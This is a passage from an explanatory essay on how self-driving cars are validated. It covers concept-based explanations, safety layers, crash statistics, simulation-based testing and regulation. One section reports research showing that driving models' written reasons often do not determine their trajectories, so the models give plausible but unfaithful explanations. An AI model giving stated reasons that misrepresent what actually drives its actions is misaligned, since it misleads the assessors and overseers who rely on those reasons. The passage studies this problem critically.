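The classifier turns the internal summary into named concepts such as "approaching stopped vehicle" or "close to cyclist". The new last stage $d'$ must base its decisions on those concepts, and a screen shows them to the person in the car. The team trained the classifier on 130 million labelled scenes and trained the whole system to imitate the original planner's driving.

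The Motional researchers then put the planner in a test car with a safety driver. In one test, the car kept stopping near a traffic cone. The safety driver assumed the cone was the cause, but the car still stopped after the team removed it. The screen showed "approaching stopped vehicle", though there was no vehicle. *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (Tomov, 2026), an account by one of the researchers, attributes this to the planner's past training data.

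In another test the car reliably stopped for a cyclist. The safety driver concluded, as any observer would have, that the planner gave way to cyclists. The concepts on the screen showed that the car had detected the cyclist, but the planner was not using that information and had chosen a trajectory that would have led to a collision. A separate emergency system had stopped the car each time. Observing more successful stops would not have revealed this, because the car's outward behaviour was correct. From then on the safety driver was more careful near cyclists.

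The team also ran a larger online study with non-experts. Participants who saw the explanations were better at predicting what the car would do in scenes from Las Vegas. The work first appeared as a preprint, *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, 2024), and Nature published it in September 2026.

CW-Net explains a real step in the decision, as few other methods do. Tomov calls the explanations "causally faithful" because the final stage acts only on the concepts. However, this covers only $d'$ and leaves $c$ and $e$ as opaque as before. In the cone test, "approaching stopped vehicle" correctly explained why the car stopped, although it misdescribed the road. Similarly, if the "close to cyclist" signal often responded to something other than cyclists, its name would mislead people even though the signal determined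 the action.

The explanation also describes $\pi'$, the modified planner, which only approximates the original. Tomov reports that driving performance differed by less than 1 per cent when the team compared CW-Net with leading planners. That small difference is reassuring, but it is an average, and two planners with equal scores can still act differently in front of the same van.

### Asking the model for its reasons

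Some newer driving models state their reasons in ordinary language. This appeals to assessors because they need no special training to read a sentence like "slowing for the pedestrian on the right." The stated reason could be untrue, so researchers have begun to test whether such reasons affect the driving.

*Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving: The KITScenes LongTail Dataset* (2026) examines models that produce some reasoning, name an action and then generate a trajectory. When the trajectory did not match the named action, the researchers calculated the motion that the action would have produced and scored both. In these cases, the named action scored better than the trajectory for most models. NVIDIA's Alpamayo models were the exception, since their trajectories scored better than their named actions.

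The researchers then tested whether the trajectories depended on the written reasoning. In Alpamayo 1.5 and Alpamayo 2, they hid the reasoning from the part of the model that generates the trajectory. In AutoVLA and OneVL, they cut the reasoning short. Planning barely changed, and it improved slightly in Alpamayo 1.5, Alpamayo 2 and AutoVLA, so the written reasons did little to determine those trajectories. Learning to write reasons during training might still have made the models drive better, but this test cannot show whether it did.

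The way developers obtain training data may be part of the explanation. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) reproduces the instructions its team gave Gemini for writing example reasoning about recorded drives. Gemini first describes the scene and the car's objective without referring to the recorded path. It then consults that path and a chart of the car's speed, and writes a two- or three-sentence causal explanation of the manoeuvre. If a human driver braked for a pothole while a pedestrian stood nearby, Gemini could easily write that the driver braked for the pedestrian. A model trained on such examples learns to produce plausible explanations, but nothing in the examples ties those explanations to the cause of the model's own actions.

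At present, stated reasons are weak evidence about the decision function. The first experiment suggests that making the car carry out the stated action would strengthen them. The words would then determine the motion, much as CW-Net's concepts do, but how the model produced the words would remain unexplained.

Nedelea's *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto* describes Reality View, a display in version 15 of Tesla's software that generates a moving image of the street and marks the car's planned turn or parking spot. The display helps a driver anticipate the next few seconds but doesn't show why the software chose that maneuver.

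### A safety layer between the network and the vehicle

The emergency system that stopped Motional's car for the cyclist is one of a group of methods that limit what the network can do without explaining how it works. Srikanth Thirumalai, who leads Waymo's onboard software, gave the reason for such methods in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), saying that even the best AI models, with trillions of parameters, still hallucinate.

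InterFuser, one of the four end-to-end autopilots that Li and colleagues tested, has a simple layer of this kind. Its network outputs a path and a map of the positions, headings and speeds of objects around the car. A hand-written controller uses the map to forecast where those objects will go, then picks the highest speed at which the car can follow the path without hitting them. An engineer can read this controller and see why it slowed the car. But the map comes from the same network as the path, so if the network misses a cyclist, the controller won't slow down for that cyclist. Li and colleagues found safety problems in all four autopilots, so the layer did not make InterFuser safe.

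NVIDIA (2026) describes Halos more broadly, as hardware, software, tools and models "from cloud to car", covering training and simulation as well as the computer in the vehicle. In the driver-assistance system that NVIDIA developed with Mercedes-Benz, a conventional safety stack built on Halos runs alongside the end-to-end network.

According to *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), Waymo's layer checks every trajectory that the driving model proposes against "hard physics-based constraints" and traffic laws. It acts as a backstop if a trajectory breaks a limit or risks a collision. The sensor fusion encoder's list of objects helps with checking for collisions, because a program can test whether a path crosses an object's position but can't test it against numbers whose meaning is unknown.

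This kind of physical check needs actuation functions regardless of how the network makes decisions. To judge whether a car may travel at 15 m/s with 30 metres of clear road, the layer needs the car's stopping distance from that speed, which is 31.7 metres with Apollo's brakes. RSS could supply the limits, with the network as the advanced controller in a simplex architecture.

It is less clear whether Waymo's layer could support a proof like the one for RSS. The simplex argument works because the decision module is simple enough to analyse. Waymo calls its layer "AI-based" and says it uses reinforcement learning (training by reward) and reasoning inspired by generative AI. Engineers could prove properties of the fixed limits, but any learned part of the checker raises the same difficulties as the network it checks. The layer may also be less independent than Waymo's description suggests.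 In the 2025 account, the world decoder that generates the trajectory also produces signals for validating it, so a single error in the decoder could affect both the trajectory and its validation.

Even a perfect layer would leave the decision function unknown, as the BMW verifier does. The car could wait ten seconds or ten minutes and stay within the layer's limits. Tight limits make the layer brake for hazards that don't exist, which was Uber's stated reason for holding back emergency braking for a second, while loose limits let through more of the network's mistakes.

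Waymo's school-bus violations are a test of such a layer in service. In December 2025, the month of its recall, the company described a layer that verifies every trajectory, but its taxis went on passing stopped school buses. Either the layer had no adequate rule for school buses, or it had one but did not receive the information that the bus's lights were on.

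## Validating a vehicle from outcomes alone

Despite the school-bus violations, Waymo has a much better crash record than human drivers. Someone deciding whether to allow its cars on the road could reasonably give that record more weight than the violations. Licensing authorities don't ask human drivers for a decision function, and drug regulators approve medicines whose mechanism nobody fully understands if trials show that they work. If the same standard is good enough for cars, trusting them doesn't require explicit definitions. A driving record also tests the sensors, software and brakes together, so it doesn't depend on anyone having modelled them correctly.

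### How many miles a clean record needs

In the paper that introduced RSS, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues answer this objection with a short lemma. Suppose a car fails with probability $p$ in each hour of driving, where $p$ is below 0.1 and the hours are independent. A tester drives it for $1/p$ hours, long enough to expect one failure. Since $1-x \ge e^{-2x}$ for small $x$, the chance of seeing no failure at all is

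$$(1-p)^{1/p} \ge e^{-2} \approx 0.135.$$

At least 13.5 per cent of the time, then, the tester cannot tell this car from one that never fails. For any $p$ below 0.1, the true chance is between 35 and 37 per cent, so the test is even weaker than the bound implies. To reduce the chance of a misleading clean record to 5 per cent, the tester has to drive for about $3/p$ hours.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues take the probability of a fatal accident in an hour of human driving to be one in a million. At 30 miles per hour, a million hours is 30 million miles, which is how far they estimate a car must drive to show that it is as safe as a human driver. They think the public will demand a car a thousand times safer, and showing that would take 30 billion miles.

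The paper's human fatality rate of one death per million hours is too high for the United States. At 30 mph, it equals 3.3 deaths per 100 million miles. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026), which compiles figures from NHTSA and the Federal Highway Administration, gives 36,560 deaths in 3.24 trillion miles for 2018, or 1.13 per 100 million, and a range of about 1.1 to 1.4 since 2014. One death per million hours would match the 2018 figure only if Americans averaged nearly 90 mph. Correcting the rate strengthens the paper's argument, because rarer deaths take longer to measure.

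| Aim, assuming no deaths during the test | Paper's estimate | At the 2018 death rate | With only a 5% chance of a misleading clean record |
|---|---|---|---|
| As safe as human drivers | 30 million miles | 89 million miles | 265 million miles |
| A thousand times safer | 30 billion miles | 89 billion miles | 265 billion miles |

The kind of miles matters too, since a company could collect them on empty roads. Some developers instead count disengagements, when a safety driver takes over, because these are much more common than crashes. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that near-accidents may not predict accidents in the rare, difficult cases.

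These calculations all concern deaths, but crashes that injure someone are hundreds of times more common, so data from a large fleet can give a good estimate of their rate.

### Waymo's crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver in the car, mostly in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles. The company compares its crashes with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The counts below follow from its published rates. The 95 per cent confidence intervals in the last column assume that crash counts follow a Poisson distribution and that the human benchmark is exact.

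| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |

The benchmark uses police crash records and mileage data for passenger vehicles in the counties where Waymo operates, excluding freeways. Crash rates are higher in dense areas, so Waymo weights the benchmark by how much its cars drive in each part of a city. It also raises the injury crash rate for human drivers to account for the 32 per cent of injury crashes that NHTSA estimates are not reported to the police. That adjustment is uncertain, but without it the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74 per cent.

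The unit of comparison can cause a larger error. In 2022, US police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, over 3.2 trillion miles. That is 1.9 crashes, but 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles. When a taxi hits another car, the taxi company records one crashed vehicle against the taxi's own miles, so its rate should be compared with the second figure. Comparing it with the first would make the taxis look nearly twice as bad as they are.

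A more serious criticism is that the benchmark includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, and people driving old cars. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, tested the effect of old cars using liability claims over 25.3 million miles. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), Waymo had 88 per cent fewer property-damage claims and 92 per cent fewer bodily-injury claims than drivers in general. The reductions were 86 and 90 per cent against drivers of recent models, so the age of the cars explains little of the difference. Nobody has made the same comparison for sober and attentive drivers, because nobody knows how many miles they drive. None of Waymo's cities gets much snow, and Waymo can't adjust for the time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night.

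Most of this research comes from Waymo or its partners. Outsiders can repeat the calculations because Waymo must file its crash reports with NHTSA, but independent work on the rates is still scarce. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids the mileage question by comparing the mix of crash types among reported crashes. It covers driverless cars from every company that reported crashes between 2021 and 2024. This method can't show whether the cars crash less often, but it can check part of the pattern found in the crash rates, and the paper concludes that the two approaches agree. In Waymo's own figures, junction crashes make up 39 per cent of the injury crashes expected from human drivers and only 8 per cent of those its cars had.

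The improvement is much smaller for front-to-rear crashes. Waymo's cars were in 88 that caused an injury, compared with an expected 169, and these now make up nearly half of all its injury crashes. Inattentive drivers may be running into the cars, and the cars may also be braking when the driver behind sees no reason to. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, so the totals fit either explanation, and an engineer trying to reduce them would have to look at why the cars braked.

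### Which severities the record can settle

In the places where Waymo drives, its rates of crashes with any injury and of crashes that set off an airbag are clearly below the human benchmark. The intervals are narrow, and no plausible correction to the benchmark would close the gap. The result has also been stable as mileage has grown. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* cites an 80 per cent reduction in injury crashes after only 7.1 million miles, and *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed study, extended the comparison to 56.7 million miles.

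The evidence on serious injuries is good for the whole fleet but limited for some cities. Waymo reports a 100 per cent reduction in serious-injury crashes in Atlanta. At the benchmark rate, human drivers would have had about two of these crashes over the same distance, and a fleet no safer than human drivers would have about a 15 per cent chance of having none.

The data are still too limited to compare Waymo's death rate with that of human drivers. At the national rate, human drivers would cause about three deaths over 271.3 million miles. A fleet with the same death rate would have a 5 per cent chance of causing none, and a single death would leave the comparison unresolved. The national rate is only a rough guide here, because it includes freeways and counts people killed, while Waymo counts vehicles involved. Waymo agrees that it has not driven far enough to judge, and for now it includes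 deaths in the category of serious injury or worse.

The company uses a safety case to decide whether a new version is safe enough to release, and uses the crash figures only as a check afterwards. This is a strong point against relying on outcomes alone, because a new company has no crash record and can only get one by exposing the public to its cars.

### When the software changes

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that changing one line of the planning code means restarting the mileage count, because the change may have introduced a failure the old software didn't have. Waymo pools the miles from all its software versions, as researchers have long done for features such as automatic emergency braking, so the pooled rate is an average over cars that may have made different decisions in the same situation.

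This matters less for a large fleet. In the first half of 2026, Waymo drove about 92 million miles in its four largest cities, or 3.5 million a week. At the human rate, a fleet driving that much would have about 13 injury crashes a week, so a release as dangerous as human drivers would stand out within days. Four weeks without a serious-injury crash would be good evidence that the release has fewer of them per mile than human drivers. Similar evidence for deaths would take about a year and a half without one, and by then the fleet would probably be running newer software.

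It is much harder to show that a new release is no worse than the last one. The pooled record contains three serious-injury crashes. If a release doubled the risk, there would be about six on average in the next 271 million miles, and the difference between three and six could easily be due to chance. The fleet could lose half its advantage in some rare situation without anyone being able to detect the loss from the totals.

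Validation doesn't have to start over after every software change. If an engineer can show that a change affects only parking, the evidence about junctions still holds. Showing this requires some knowledge of how the software makes decisions. In a modular autopilot, the engineer may be able to trace which components use the changed code. Retraining an end-to-end network can alter every weight, so it is not obvious which of the old evidence, if any, still applies.

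### Why a good simulator can mislead

A simulator can supply billions of miles cheaply if its world behaves like the real one. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that a tester might validate a simulator for one driving policy, and argue that this says little about the next. Let $p$ be the real accident probability of a policy $\pi$, and $\hat p$ the probability in the simulator, with

$$|p - \hat p| < \epsilon$$

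for some tiny $\epsilon$. Now a developer replaces $\pi$ with $\pi'$, which once in a hundred million times does something odd that confuses human drivers and causes a crash. The old policy never did this, so the simulator may contain no model of how people react to it, and its estimate for $\pi$ was still excellent.

In the merge example, suppose the old policy always stopped at the yield sign and waited. The simulator's developers model the van driver's response with a function fitted to recordings of drivers approaching a stationary car. The new policy creeps forward while it waits. Some real drivers would brake and some would swerve into the next lane, but the simulated driver carries on because the recordings include no reactions to a creeping car. In simulation, the new policy therefore looks as safe as the old one.

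The argument proves that validating a simulator for one policy doesn't guarantee that it is valid for another. It doesn't prove that simulators are usually wrong about new policies, and a model of human drivers based on varied traffic may still work well for a new policy. A tester can check by running both policies in the simulator, listing the situations that only the new one creates, and studying how real drivers respond to them, though rare situations will still be easy to miss.

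Simulation can provide evidence about deaths that road mileage can't yet give. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and substituted its software for the people involved. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82 per cent when it replaced the driver who had to respond. These results depend on how well the reconstruction represents the other driver, who in the real crash was reacting to the person the software replaced.

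### Searching for rare failures

Most simulated miles are as uneventful as most real ones. Accelerated testing makes dangerous events more common and then corrects for having done so. The correction comes from importance sampling, a standard statistical method. If $P(x)$ is the probability of a traffic situation $x$ on real roads and $Q(x)$ its probability in the test, the real crash probability is

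$$\Pr(\text{crash}) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}\!\left[\mathbf{1}_{\text{crash}}(x)\,\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}\right],$$

where the first factor is 1 if the car crashes and 0 if it doesn't.

For example, suppose that in one approach out of 10,000 another driver ignores a yield sign, and that the car under test crashes in one out of 100 of those cases. The crash rate is one in a million approaches, so a tester who wanted to see 100 crashes would have to simulate 100 million. If the simulator makes the other driver ignore the sign in half of the approaches, each of those counts for only 1/5,000 of a natural one. In 20,000 runs the tester sees about 100 crashes, and the estimate is

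$$\frac{100 \times 1/5{,}000}{20{,}000} = \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000}.$$

The answer is the same with 5,000 times fewer runs.

Choosing a good $Q$ is difficult in real traffic because many vehicles could misbehave at many different moments. In a 2023 paper in *Nature*, Feng and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a network to select when the surrounding vehicles misbehave. They removed uneventful stretches from the training data so that the network learned only from critical ones. They reported a speed-up of 1,000 to 100,000 times, and they also ran the method on test tracks, where a real automated car reacted to simulated traffic.

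The method needs no information about how the tested car makes decisions, which makes it the best technical answer to the mileage problem. It does require an accurate estimate of how often people misbehave. If drivers in the example ignored the sign once in 2,000 approaches instead of once in 10,000, the true crash rate would be five times the estimate. The test must also be able to produce every kind of situation that leads to a crash. If the simulator has no glare, weighting cannot account for crashes caused by glare on a wet road. The arithmetic stays valid after a software change, but situations that were dangerous for the old version may be harmless for the new one, and the tester would then have to search for dangerous situations again.

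*TeraSim* (2025) presents a later simulator that generates traffic continuously instead of replaying fixed scenarios. The paper tested Autoware's planning module in about 6,000 runs and estimated $4.16 \times 10^{-3}$ crashes per mile, or one every 240 miles. It reports this as about 2,000 times the human rate. Its human figure matches crashes per mile, but crashed vehicles per mile would be a fairer comparison and would put the ratio closer to 1,300. The human figure also seems to include only police-reported crashes, while a simulator records every contact. The planner looks poor by any of these measures, but the exact rate is hard to trust without a road crash rate for the same planner. The planner received the true positions of all objects, so the result leaves out perception errors.

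### Reference drivers

The oracle needs a standard to judge whether the car should have avoided a particular crash. Neither a crash rate, real or simulated, nor a network with no readable rules provides one. A reference-driver model does, by describing an imaginary driver exactly enough to simulate. The tester simulates this driver in the same situation, and the car fails if it crashes and the driver doesn't. Because the oracle supplies the explicit decision function, the tester can use this method even when the autopilot is opaque.

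Suppose the human reference driver takes one second to react and then brakes at 6 m/s². At 50 km/h this driver needs 30 metres to stop. A car at that speed fails the test if it hits a pedestrian who stepped out 35 metres ahead, but not if the pedestrian stepped out 25 metres ahead. An automated car that reacts in 0.3 seconds and brakes equally hard needs only about 20 metres, so it would pass the test even if it hit the pedestrian at 25 metres, a crash it could have avoided.

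Waymo's reference driver is "non-impaired with eyes on the conflict", or NIEON. This standard is more demanding than the average driver in Waymo's crash statistics, since real people are sometimes drunk or looking elsewhere. Waymo uses the NIEON model to judge collision avoidance before release, but can't turn it into a benchmark crash rate, for the same reason that nobody has compared Waymo's cars with sober and attentive drivers.

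European law contains something similar for vehicles that cut in. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles, requires the car to avoid a collision if the time to collision at the moment of the cut-in is at least

$$\frac{v_{\text{rel}}}{2\beta} + \rho + \frac{\tau}{2}.$$

Here $v_{\text{rel}}$ is the speed at which the car is closing on the other vehicle, $\beta$ is the car's deceleration (6 m/s² for most cars), $\rho$ is the 0.1 seconds it may take to start braking, and $\tau$ is the 0.3 seconds it may take to reach full braking. At a closing speed of 50 km/h, the limit is 1.41 seconds. The rule applies if the other vehicle was visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand.

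No human reacts in 0.1 seconds, so the regulation's reference is a machine, and the formula is an actuation function for that machine. The formula also allows for a gradual start to braking. A car that braked with the slow build-up measured for Apollo would fail. If it started braking 1.41 seconds before collision, with a closing speed of 50 km/h and no reaction delay, it would still hit the other vehicle at a closing speed of about 31 km/h.

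Under the regulation, a merging vehicle should not make traffic with priority slow down. The outer limit is based on an approaching driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes at no more than 3 m/s². When Apollo pulls out at 9.2 m/s in front of a van doing 80 km/h, this limit requires a gap of about 48 metres, compared with 91 metres under the RSS parameters used earlier. Much of the difference arises because RSS also leaves room for the merging car to brake hard immediately after it merges.

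A regulator that measures a car against a reference driver can therefore leave the car's decision function undefined, but someone still has to define how the reference driver decides and brakes.

### What approval authorities accept

The UN's new global rules take effect in January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). One version, UN Regulation No. 185, is for countries where an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale. The other, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, also suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. According to a session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the draft rules rely less on fixed pass-or-fail tests than on the company's safety management system, its safety case, and its monitoring of vehicles in service.

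A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For example, a developer might claim that the car gives way correctly at junctions, support this with simulated tests, and support the simulations with measurements from a track. An assessor can challenge any step of the argument. The different kinds of evidence can make up for one another's weaknesses, but the quality of the approval depends on how thoroughly the assessor checks the argument.

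The UN rules require automated vehicles to be as safe as a "competent and careful" human driver. In May 2026, Britain proposed guidance under which the manufacturer would explain how it had interpreted this standard. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes a revised proposal that lets the manufacturer use reference drivers, rules of behaviour or a combination, with no presumption that any of these is better. Two companies could therefore meet the same requirement using different interpretations of competent and careful driving. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act, passed in 2024, uses almost the same phrase, "careful and competent human drivers".

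China published its first mandatory standard for these systems, GB 44721-2026, on 30 July 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it applies to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types a year later. Newsgd's *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems* lists simulation, field tests and road tests among the requirements, and IGARR's notice *China* (2026) also lists an assessment of the safety case. China told the UN working group that its national rules build on the global draft and are more detailed.

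The United States has so far relied mainly on crash reports, investigations and recalls, as in the school-bus case. NHTSA invited public comment on the draft UN regulation in its *Notice and Request for Comment*. In October 2026 it submitted a paper to the UN group listing possible chapters, which GlobalAutoRegs (2026) summarises. The list includes a safety case and advanced verification methods as non-binding topics for discussion.

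All these regimes rely on simulation, so someone has to decide which simulators are credible. Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published* reported in November 2026 on ISO/PAS 34506, the first international scheme for qualifying them. An assessor looks at how well the simulator performs, how its makers developed it and how the tester uses it. The tester's use matters most for the problem of changing policies, because a simulator that is adequate for one use may be inadequate for another. The standard can support an application under the UN regulation but doesn't replace its requirements. EU law is stricter in that it does not let simulation replace the physical tests it prescribes.

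The European regulation also shows why authorities don't require only a clean record. It suggests a target of $10^{-7}$ deaths per hour of operation for new systems. To demonstrate this by driving, with a 5 per cent risk of a misleading result, a manufacturer would need 30 million hours without a death, or 900 million miles at 30 mph. The regulation instead requires evidence that the vehicle will not increase risk compared with manual driving, both overall and in each safety-relevant scenario. The second condition prevents a company from offsetting extra danger to cyclists with fewer crashes at junctions.

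The regulation's disclosure requirements are fairly demanding. Under the original 2022 text, which the Commission amended in March 2026, the manufacturer must explain the system's functions and control strategies to the approval authority. The outline of the system must include a "characterisation of decision-making". The manufacturer must also analyse how the system makes decisions in emergencies, in dealing with other road users and in following traffic law. It may keep this analysis confidential but must let inspectors see it. In terms of the five senses of "explicit", these provisions require disclosure to the assessor and a statement of what the system should do. They don't require a mathematical definition of the decision function or a proof about it. The published summaries of the UN and Chinese rules include no such requirement either, though a summary is weaker evidence than the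 legal text.

One clause requires the manufacturer to list every input variable and describe how each one affects the system's behaviour. This would be difficult for an end-to-end autopilot if an authority read it literally, because nobody can describe the effect of each of the millions of numbers that enter a network like Wayve's. A manufacturer could instead list the cameras and radars and explain what each is for. The authority then makes spot checks to establish that the safety argument is "understandable and logical" and that the manufacturer has implemented it, and it tests selected functions on a track and in traffic.
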